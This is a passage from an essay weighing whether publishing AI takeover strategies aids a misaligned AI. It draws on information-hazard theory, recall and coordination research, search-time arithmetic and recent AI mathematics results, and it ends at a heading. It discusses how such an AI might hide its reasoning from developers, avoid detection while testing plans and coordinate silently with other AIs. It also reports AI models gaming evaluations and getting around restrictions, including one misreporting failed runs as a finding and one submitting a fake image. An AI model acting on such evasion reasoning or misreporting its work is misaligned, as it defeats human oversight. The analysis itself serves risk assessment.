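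Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes a similar result with a business in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He told Fable 5.2 to launch a company that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick said he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had come up with the plan. He was less sure that Fable could run the business, partly because it seemed to assume some of the necessary infrastructure would be easy to create. He stopped the experiment before finding out.

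Both cases may support the argument less than they seem to. The models had good ideas and lacked the means to carry them out, but a workable experiment is itself an idea, and a research direction without one is only an outline. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. It had the skill to run the experiment properly, and a single sentence of advice would probably have been enough to prevent the mistake.

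In another example from Mollick's account, he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it engaging. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint, but never noticed one by itself. Such a system is between the two thresholds, because it can do something that it hasn't thought of doing. Mollick admits that it's sometimes hard to tell whether the model's taste or his instructions were at fault.

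These models therefore seem able to devise many outlines on their own, but not some of the details that make an outline work. This is more reassuring for someone who publishes a broad scenario than for a researcher who publishes those details. However, none of these tasks resembled a takeover, and a model's choice of literature websites is weak evidence about its ability to find weaknesses in institutions.

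Agents find some unwanted strategies without help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, unprompted, got around restrictions in ways nobody had intended, with minimal real-world impact. These workarounds were small, so they are better evidence about p for simple strategies than for complicated ones.

A better model isn't always better at everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important, but says it barely improved on Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, on some other tests. Opus 5.5 was still ahead on a few tests where a judge rates a finished piece of work, and Mowshowitz prefers it for editing. A single scale of ability, like the one on which the researcher's strategy had thresholds of 60 and 70,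 can't represent these differences. A new model might be better at executing strategies but no better at finding them, which would put it further into the gap than the model it replaced.

There is also some evidence that software built around a model can help it carry out tasks. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, tested an earlier model called Fable 5 in a loop where a second agent played a demanding client. According to 新智元, this agent opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center believes the loop turned extra spending into better work. So a model can get more done without planning better, which would widen any gap between its execution and its planning.

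But the critics had limits. When the Center used AI judges instead of human ones to score the projects, they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which you could detect only by opening the model itself. Copies of an AI that check one another's work may approve a bad plan for the same reason one of them proposed it.

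### What the speed of progress does

If abilities improve quickly, AI systems don't stay between the thresholds for long. On the imaginary scale, the researcher's gap was 10 points wide. The best systems would cross it in six months if they gained 20 points a year, and in one month if they gained 120. They may even skip it, because developers release models one at a time, and a model at 58 might be followed by one at 75.

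Recent progress has been fast enough to take this seriously. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8%, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Some of the earlier gain came from better software around the models. Planning has also improved quickly, at least in games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a hard strategy game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

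Arbital points out that an AI's abilities could rise suddenly if its performance improves a lot with more hardware and much more hardware is available. An AI that could obtain computing power for itself might not have to wait for its developers to provide it.

But a gap that closes in six months still matters if harm can happen within those months. Suppose a misaligned system can't yet devise a published strategy itself, and having access to it gives the system an extra 1% chance of taking over each month. Over six months, the added risk is almost 6%. A takeover is by definition lasting, so if one happened in that time, it wouldn't help that the system could have found the strategy itself by the seventh month.

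The effect of publication depends on how long the strategy takes compared with the gap, meaning the period when an AI could carry out the strategy but not devise it. If a plan takes two years and the gap lasts six months, the AI will be able to devise the plan long before it could finish it, so publication would at most give it an early start. If the plan takes a week, the AI could finish it well within the gap. Rapid progress also gives people less time to respond. A researcher who posts about a weakness might expect defenders to fix it within a year, but that would be too late if a system able to exploit it arrived in three months.

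Less capable models also pass through the gap, and the researcher's post would be available to them too. Companies sell several models at once, from small cheap ones to their strongest, and other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If a leading model enters the gap in January and leaves it in July, an open-weight model might enter in July and leave the following January, and smaller models might come through later still.

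By the time later systems enter the gap, though, defenders could ask a stronger AI, already past the devising threshold, to look for the same weakness. It might well find the weakness, and if it was on the defenders' side, they could fix the problem before a weaker system was able to exploit it. When the first system enters the gap, there is no stronger AI to ask, so defenders have only what people have already thought of.

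## Does publication draw attention to a strategy or shorten the search for it?

Publication can both draw attention to a strategy and shorten the search for it, even if the AI could have devised the strategy without help. An AI that could think of a plan may not have done so yet, and an AI with thousands of candidate plans may never have looked closely at the one that works. A post can lead either AI to consider that plan first. This hardly matters if the AI can test plans quickly and in private, because it saves so little time. It matters much more if each test is slow, expensive or likely to alert somebody.

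### Ideas, data and attention

Most discussions of dangerous knowledge use terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Just learning that somebody else has succeeded can also help.

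Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public, which he calls an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the best one. If public debate about defence concentrates on one kind of weapon, the adversary can infer that this kind deserves a closer look. The more accurately defenders identify society's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

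The researcher's post may be an idea hazard if nobody has had her idea before, and also a data hazard if it includes facts she discovered about a particular type of institution. If somebody described the same weakness years ago in a comment that nobody read, her post is mainly an attention hazard.

The definition covers only true information, so a takeover scenario that couldn't work isn't this kind of information hazard, though its author may not know that it would fail. A summary of Bostrom's paper for the research group Convergence Analysis suggests the term "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. The term probably fits most fiction about AI takeovers.

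Bostrom's examples of adversaries are people and states. He lists AI as a separate danger and says it would have to be very advanced to threaten anyone through its own ingenuity. Applying attention hazards to an AI that reads forum posts extends his idea, and it isn't obvious what "attention" means for such an AI.

### Can you draw a model's attention to something it has already read?

A model can train on a text without being able to recall its contents later. Secrecy may therefore still help, although *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argued that it comes too late for a system that has read the whole internet.

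Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to that fact and had it supply the rest. To test recall, they asked about the same fact in new wording and from both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading models, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without thinking first.

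Recall failed mainly on obscure facts. The leading models had stored these almost as often as popular facts, but the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25%. A strategy that appears once in an old comment thread is similar to an obscure fact, so a model might have stored it and still not think of it. A popular new post about the strategy could make the model more likely to think of it.

However, when the models thought before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. An AI planning something as risky as a takeover would presumably think for a long time, so it should depend less on what comes to mind first. Attention hazards should therefore matter most for systems that act quickly or think little.

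### How much does one more story add?

A common reply is that the internet already has so many stories about hostile AI that another makes no difference. Research on recall mostly supports this for familiar strategies. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list academic references on 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted this formula:

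quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic appears in the training text), and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more controlled test. The researchers invented facts, inserted them into the training text of small models at different rates, and gave the models a multiple-choice exam. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact had appeared in a model's training.

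Because the relationship is logarithmic, each repetition adds less than the one before. Going from one mention to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If 1,000 stories already describe a strategy, one more adds about a 700th as much as the second mention of a new strategy. So the reply is right about another story in which an AI copies itself onto the internet, but it hardly applies to the researcher's strategy, which no earlier story describes.

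Her post might still have almost no effect on what a model recalls. The bottom of an S-shaped curve is nearly flat, so a model may recall nothing about a topic it has seen once or twice. But P and S both raise quality in the formula, so a larger model can recall rarer material, perhaps including a post too obscure for this year's models.

A model that can look things up depends less on how often information appears in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 training documents as on questions whose answers appeared in five or fewer. Frequency made less difference when the researchers supplied relevant text with the question. An AI with web access could get the same benefit from a single post if it searched for the subject.

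All these experiments used questions with definite answers. A planning AI has to think of the weakness described in a post without a question to prompt it. That is probably harder than answering a direct question, and the experiments don't measure it.

### Which plan comes to mind first?

When a question has many good answers, language models tend to favour the same few. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made this well known by showing that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses seemed to fall into two groups, comparing time to either a river or a weaver.

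In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found one dominant answer and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some responses offered several metaphors). Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the famous example makes the models look more alike than they are.

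They also criticised the original study for not comparing the models with people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 23 open-weight models and 13 languages. In every language except Basque, answers from two different models were more alike than answers from two different people. The average similarity was 0.75 for models and 0.66 for people, on a scale where 1 means the measure detects no difference between two answers.

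If models converge on takeover plans as they do on metaphors, a famous scenario could become the plan that most of them produce first. This would matter more if an AI takes the first plan that seems good enough than if it compares many before choosing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, and an AI looking for alternatives could prompt itself in the same way.

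### Could several AIs settle on the same plan?

Being well known can also make a plan useful in a way unrelated to its quality. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth's only advantage over thousands of other meeting places is that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

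Suppose a takeover strategy works only if several AI systems act together, and they can't exchange messages without alerting people. Each system should then choose the plan it expects the others to choose, even if it knows a better one. A published plan that all of them have read is an obvious candidate. Publication could therefore affect even an AI that is efficient in Yudkowsky's sense. The AI could have devised the plan itself, but publication gives it a reason to expect the others to choose that plan.

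Language models are fairly good at this kind of coordination. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player tried to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. The models did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group, whose questions depended more on shared culture.

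Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. Copies of one model therefore have the least need for a published plan, since the same options already tend to stand out to them. Systems from different companies have more to gain from a text they have all read, but they may still fail to agree if a different part of it stands out to each.

More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then often picked the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. A much more intelligent AI might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that intelligence alone solves the problem. It also suggests that a shared text could help otherwise very capable systems.

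Defenders can read published strategies too. If every AI expects the others to follow a famous scenario, people can expect the same and watch for its first steps. An attacker needs a plan that its allies will think of but its opponents won't, so a post that is popular among AI researchers but unknown to the people who run the relevant institutions would be more useful to it than a bestselling book.

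The researcher's post probably wouldn't become a focal point unless it became famous. Until then, the worry is that it gives an AI a new idea. Once the idea is widely discussed, it is no longer new, and the worry is that many AIs will think of it before any other strategy and expect one another to do the same.

### What concealment gives away

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to keep attention away from a dangerous idea often backfire. An adversary who learns that you are hiding an idea may conclude it is valuable and put more effort into it. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

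In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. According to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The change was easy to notice for anyone who knew the field. During the war, Time magazine reported that *The Physical Review*, a leading American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret.

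Withholding the articles created an attention hazard, because Flerov could tell from their absence which subject to look at, but it still protected the data on how to build a bomb. He was unusually well placed to notice the gap because he had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. His letter wasn't the only evidence of the Western project, since Soviet intelligence confirmed it before the army recalled him from the front in 1943.

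If a researcher never posts an idea, nobody will notice that it is missing, because nobody expected the post. Deleting a post after a week can draw attention to it, because replies and archived copies may survive, and the deletion shows that somebody thought the idea was dangerous. Labels can also draw attention. If a forum let authors tag posts that AI companies shouldn't use for training, and a company ignored the tags, its models would receive a list of the ideas that knowledgeable people considered most useful to a hostile AI.

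An author's identity can also be informative. Bostrom calls this a signalling hazard, a risk that arises when an action reveals something about the person who took it. An AI might reasonably look at a weakness that a respected security expert describes vaguely before one that a novelist describes in more detail.

### How long does the search take?

A simple model shows how much a hint can save. Suppose there are N candidate strategies and k of them work. The AI checks them one at a time in random order, never checks the same one twice, and stops at the first that works. On average, it needs this many checks:

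(N + 1) / (k + 1)

A deck of cards shows why. Cut the Knot's *Waiting for an Ace* asks how many cards you have to turn over, on average, to find the first ace. The four aces divide the other 48 cards into five groups: those before the first ace, those between each ace and the next, and those after the last. In a shuffled deck, the groups have the same average size by symmetry, which is 48/5 = 9.6 cards. The first ace comes right after the first group, so its average position is 9.6 + 1 = 10.6. The formula gives the same answer, (52 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 10.6.

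Suppose there are a million candidate strategies and nine of them work. The AI would need about 100,000 checks on average to find one. If a publication narrows the field to 1,000 candidates, one of which works, the average falls to about 500. That makes the search 200 times shorter, but the practical effect depends on how fast the AI can check candidates.

| Searcher | Without the hint | With the hint |
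|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI copies, each making one check a second | 100 seconds | half a second |
| One AI making one check a second | 28 hours | 8 minutes |
| An AI limited to ten checks a day | 27 years | 50 days |
| A person making one check a day | 274 years | 1.4 years |

(The half second comes from dividing 500 checks by 1,000 copies. In reality the copies would need one second, because that is how long a single check takes.)

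The argument is nearly right for the thousand copies. Publication saves them a minute and a half of searching, and making them search that much longer would not make them noticeably safer. But the hint makes a hopeless search feasible for the person, which is one reason the argument is weak when applied to human adversaries.

The model assumes that the AI can list all the candidates, that every check takes the same time and gives the right answer, and that any working strategy is good enough. It also assumes that the hint is true, meaning that one of the 1,000 published candidates works.

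Random search order is probably the least realistic assumption, because a competent planner starts with the most promising ideas. Suppose the AI can discard 99.9% of the million candidates at a glance without losing any of the nine that work. It would then need about 100 checks on average to find a working strategy in its own shortlist of 1,000, compared with about 500 for the published shortlist, which contains only one. The published list would help the AI only if the authors' judgement added something to its own, for instance by helping it discard more candidates.

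The model also treats 1,000 copies as 1,000 times faster than one. If they all worked through the list in the same order, they would take 28 hours, the same as a single copy. Copies of an AI tend to think alike, so this could happen by accident, but the AI could easily prevent it by giving each copy a different part of the list.

### When does the saving matter to an AI?

The hint matters when the AI can't check strategies just by thinking about them. An AI might be able to test a piece of software thousands of times a minute on its own copy. But to learn how a particular institution would respond to an unusual request, it might have to make the request and wait, perhaps for days, however fast it thinks. The AI limited to ten checks a day is in this position, and the hint saves it 27 years of searching.

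Testing strategies in the real world can also alert people. Suppose each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making somebody suspicious enough to shut the AI down. With a million candidates and nine that work, the AI has about a 0.9% chance of finding a working strategy before that happens. With the published shortlist, its chance is about 63%. The AI could have devised the strategy eventually without the shortlist, but people would almost certainly have stopped it first.

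The same applies if computation is scarce. A misaligned AI that runs on its developer's machines may have to plan between assigned tasks, while the developer reads its written reasoning. If one check takes an hour of thought and the AI can hide ten hours of thought a day, it is again limited to ten checks a day. An AI that controls its own data centre doesn't have this problem, but it may first need a working strategy to get the data centre.

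A published hint would save a misaligned AI the most search time before it had plenty of hardware, and it might have to carry out the early part of a takeover then. With that hardware, a superintelligence could examine more ideas in an afternoon than people have ever written down. Arguments about publication often go wrong by considering only an AI that can already search quickly and unobserved.

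Defenders also gain from a shorter search. If a security team can examine one candidate a day, the same publication cuts its search from 274 years to 1.4 years. When the attacker is a thousand fast copies of an AI and the defender is a human team, publication saves the defender far more time than it saves the attacker. Publication may still not help defenders more overall, because they also have to fix the weaknesses they find and may need to fix all of them, while the attacker needs only one.

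### When is there no saving?

A published list doesn't shorten the AI's search if the strategies on it are no more likely to work than the rest. In the example, nine in a million candidates work. If the 1,000 published strategies are no better than a random sample, there is more than a 99% chance that none of them works. The AI will need 100,000 checks on average to find a strategy that works, whether or not it starts with the published ones.

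Some published strategies may be worse than ones picked at random. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the plot about Sable partly because it was easy to write, and novelists choose exciting plots. Defenders may also have read the good ones. If they block one of the nine working strategies because it appeared in print, eight are left, and the AI's average search rises from 100,000 checks to about 111,000.

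Publishing unworkable strategies can also make a workable one harder to find. If only one of 1,000 published strategies works, an AI would have to check about 500 on average to find it. If there were also 9,000 unworkable stories that looked just as plausible, it would have to check about 5,000. This is a better reason not to worry about the large amount of AI fiction than the claim that a capable AI has already thought of it all. But it only holds if the AI can't tell a serious analysis from a thriller, and current models usually can.

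One more typical story adds little to such a list, but a story with a good strategy can shorten the search noticeably. If the researcher adds a second working strategy to a list of 1,000 that had only one, the average number of checks needed to find one that works falls from about 500 to 334. An AI limited to ten checks a day would save more than two weeks.

People disagree about how often new posts contain good strategies. In the forum thread *self censoring on ai x risk discussions*, a commenter reassures someone who is afraid to share their ideas, saying that others have probably had them already and may have tested any good ones. The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* finds it implausible that the important threats are already public. It argues that as powerful AI gets closer, people can make more realistic assumptions about what such systems will be able to do,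 which safeguards they will face and what they will have access to.

For detailed strategies, publication seems more likely to shorten the search than to draw attention. Someone writing a plan in 2010 had to guess what AI systems would be like, while someone writing in 2026 can start from systems that exist. The general outlines have changed much less, and a new post about them probably adds little.

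### Recognising a good idea and finding one

It is often easier to check an answer than to find it, because finding it means ruling out many other possibilities. If you ask someone which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051, they may need several minutes. If you suggest 83 and 97, they can check with one multiplication.

Calderon and colleagues found something similar in language models. A model may be able to name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig, yet fail to answer when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The models did worse on such reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could choose from four options. They had stored enough information to recognise the answer, but the question alone didn't lead them to retrieve it.

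If an AI can list every candidate strategy and recognise a good one, it can devise a good strategy by working through the list. This supports the argument's second premise, and the only remaining question is how much time and computation the search takes. But the AI has to produce the list itself. If a strategy depends on a combination the AI has never considered, like the beaver's dam with a honeycomb structure, it won't be among the million candidates, and checking them faster won't help.

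Recognising a good strategy can be difficult too, as it was for the managers in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess experiments. A takeover strategy is harder to judge than a chess move, let alone a multiplication. An AI can see whether a plan's steps fit together, but it may have to test how real people and institutions respond to know whether the plan would work.

Bostrom's distinction between ideas and data applies here too. An idea helps the AI find strategies, because it adds one the AI might have missed or leads it to consider one sooner. Data can help it check whether a strategy would work. If the researcher writes only that a certain type of institution might have a weakness, an AI still has to find out whether it does, perhaps through trials that could expose the AI. She would save it that work by including the evidence that convinced her.

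## Do AI systems find things that nobody has written down?

By late 2026, AI systems had settled mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades, so they could not have learned the answers from any text. This is the strongest evidence that an AI can devise things as well as recall them, which the argument's second premise requires. It applies only partly to takeover strategies, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a plan that involves people may take months and still give an unclear result.

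### Three results from mathematics

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space in a regular way. It asks whether every such rule must keep some smaller flat slice of the space within itself, other than the zero point alone. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader family of spaces, but the problem was still open for Hilbert spaces, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. An unreleased version of Claude built a rule for a Hilbert space that keeps no such slice, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and that the formal version passed three proof-checking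 programs.

Two days later, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that if you can stretch and bend a four-dimensional space until it matches an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, you can also do it smoothly, without leaving a crease. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) likens a counterexample to a wrinkled sphere that you can't iron smooth without cutting it. OpenAI's system found such spheres. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the proof that one exists, and the papers describe infinitely many, according to *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026).

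In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many optimisation problems are extremely hard, even if you only want an answer slightly better than a standard method gives. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. In messages he posted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information, so that a test can detect errors. She called the new code "alien craziness"; it was neither of the two codes she would have recognised.

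AI companies announce their successes, so three famous ones don't show how often the systems fail. But a misaligned AI would need only one good strategy, so the systems' best work matters here even if it is rare.

The Unique Games result is a proof of a general statement, while both December results are counterexamples. The counterexamples alone might suggest that AI is good at finding strange objects but poor at building long arguments. This difference matters for strategy because finding one weakness in a defence is like finding a counterexample, while a complete takeover plan is more like a proof, in which every step has to hold.

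### How much did the systems owe to published work?

One of OpenAI's two routes to the Poincaré result relied heavily on ideas that people had already published. It used "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, says that the proof follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop. The AI did the part that nobody had managed. An AI that devised a takeover this way would be filling in a published outline.

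But OpenAI's other route uses monopoles instead of lasagna modules, and it is the one with a Lean proof. If Morrison and colleagues had kept their papers private, the conjecture would presumably have been settled anyway. This is an example of the weak claim, that an AI denied one strategy would find another as good. It doesn't show what the AI could have done without any of the published geometry, since the monopole route also builds on established subjects.

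The Unique Games proof is similar. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a more natural proof that uses a different code. If she is right, the AI reached the goal by a different route from the one an expert would have chosen. People were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread.

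Several AI systems may also become able, at about the same time, to find an idea that no person has had. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture from the 1970s about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. The conjecture is that no reasonably small set of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, although a small set can compute the similar-looking determinant. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives both proofs' bounds. Anthropic's is somewhat stronger, so the proofs probably differ.

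However, people had already posed all of these questions, and a famous conjecture is a published hint about where to look. A misaligned AI wouldn't need anyone to suggest the broad question of how to gain power. But the researcher's unposted strategy starts with a much narrower question, whether one type of institution has a particular weakness, and perhaps nobody else has thought to ask it.

An AI may also fail to find something within its reach because it doesn't try hard enough. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a member of staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeros obey the hypothesis. It was sceptical of its finding at first, and reached the final result only after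 "some encouraging prompts". Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited.

A published strategy could have the same effect as those prompts. It shows that somebody knowledgeable thinks an approach is worth exploring, which might keep an AI working on an idea it would otherwise have dropped. An AI seriously planning a takeover would presumably need less encouragement, though it might still give up too early on an approach that its training text describes as hopeless.

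On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a generalised version of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Only about three months separated the failed attempt in August from the reported proof, so an author who finds that today's models can't devise her strategy learns little about what next year's models could devise.

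### How could a model get beyond its training text?

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that starts from an old statistical idea. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species you have caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 in 100. If you had caught every species in your collection many times, you would expect to find few new ones.

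The same reasoning applies to facts. If many facts appear only once in a model's training text, there are probably many true facts that don't appear at all. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this to show that a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often its statements are true, must state falsehoods at least about as often as its training text contains one-off facts. But they assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model under that assumption would almost never find a new fact.

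Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption. They divide possible statements into those the model has seen, a "frontier" of plausible but unsettled ones, and a vast remainder that are almost all false. A chemist's hunch that two elements form a certain compound would be on the frontier, while a random string of chemical symbols would not. Each frontier statement has a chance of being true that lies between two numbers, α and β. If you ignore some small statistical terms, the expected share of a model's statements that are discoveries then has a lower and an upper limit:

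α(1 − ρ)(μ − e) ≤ discoveries ≤ β(μ + e)

Here μ is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, e measures how badly calibrated the model is, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that miss the frontier. If μ is 0.3, e is 0, ρ is 0.4, and frontier statements have a 10% to 50% chance of being true, then between 1.8% and 15% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

The model also makes false guesses in fixed proportion to its discoveries. If half of its frontier statements are true, it makes one false guess for each discovery, and if only a tenth are true, it makes nine. More ambitious ideas are false more often because they lie further from what the training text supports.

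### What happened when researchers tested the theory

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two fairly small open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, to predict new materials. Each model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure without the atoms' names, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database. The test materials first appeared in a copy from September 2025, after both models' original training ended, so neither could have memorised them.

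The researchers varied how many training examples came from a combination of elements that appeared only once. With no such examples, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new materials with 16 attempts at each. When all the examples were of this kind, it found 27.8%. When the researchers withheld the crystal structure, the gain was almost the same, from 13.9% to 20.6%.

In a second test, in genetics, the models had to choose a single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would alter its activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. Both models again made more discoveries as the share of one-off examples rose.

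More reasoning helped the models find more materials at every setting, but it didn't remove the advantage of one-off facts. The advantage persisted when the researchers held the variety of the training set constant, so greater variety didn't explain it. It disappeared when they trained the models on the same examples three or five times, which made the models worse calibrated. Models trained on genetics alone made few discoveries in materials, and one-off facts didn't help them. So an AI that makes discoveries in mathematics won't necessarily make them in politics or business, though much larger models with broader training may transfer their skills better than these did.

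In this theory, one-off facts matter because of their share of the whole training set, which a single forum post changes by far too little to measure. Another of the team's experiments is closer to the researcher's dilemma. They gave gpt-oss-20b some or all of an explanation written by Claude Opus 5, which had seen the correct answer. The first quarter of the explanation didn't improve on the 27.8% the model scored without it. The first half raised the score to 56.4%, and the whole explanation to 97.3%.

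The last figure is unsurprising, because a complete explanation practically gives the answer away. The more informative results are that a short introduction to the right line of thought did not help this model, while half of the reasoning doubled its success rate. If the same is true of takeover strategies, a vague outline would help a near-human-level system very little, but a careful partial analysis could help it a lot, even without the conclusion.

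### What about the evidence that models can't do this?

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested more open-ended research by turning 30 neuroscience papers into branching investigations. An AI agent had to propose a topic, design a study, read the result and decide what to do next. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, explored only about 35% of the available topics. Cui also included plausible false results. Many of the models judged these little better than chance when they saw them out of context, and sometimes did worse during an investigation. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 also did worse on papers published after its training data ended, so some of their apparent skill was probably memory.

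These results are weak evidence about the systems of December 2026, because every model in the test came out between January and September 2025. The scoring was also too strict, because the software accepted a proposal only if its wording was close to something in the original paper. An agent with a better idea than the scientists' would have received a hint that it was wrong. The test is still a useful reminder that research often involves misleading results, and that a system that is good at generating ideas isn't necessarily good at noticing when a result is misleading.

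Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a much stronger claim, that language models can't go beyond their training data. They asked a model to generate readings from an electrical experiment and compared these with real measurements. The generated readings were far too tidy, with voltage, current and resistance agreeing almost perfectly, and they were still poor when the model had the full procedure.

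But not even a superintelligence could deduce the random noise in a particular sensor. The experiment shows only that a model can't replace a measurement by thinking. The mathematical results of the same year contradict the broader claim that a model can't have a new idea.

A cleaner test would check whether a model trained only on text from before a discovery can make that discovery itself. A modern model may simply remember it. People have proposed an "Einstein test" of this kind for AI. A model with no text from after 1913 would be a natural candidate, since Einstein completed general relativity in 1915.

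In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. They didn't test whether it could rediscover anything found after 1913, and it would have been a poor candidate for that test. When asked about historical events from before its cutoff, its best version could correctly describe and date only 6.2% of them, compared with 34.5% for Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff. If a model recalls so little about events before its cutoff, its failure to anticipate general relativity wouldn't tell you much about a modern AI.

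A success would also be hard to interpret, because later information leaks into the training data. TypewriterLM's data included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library records had dated some long-running periodicals by their first issue and the filter had missed the later volumes. For now, historical models don't provide evidence for or against the argument.

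### From proofs to plans

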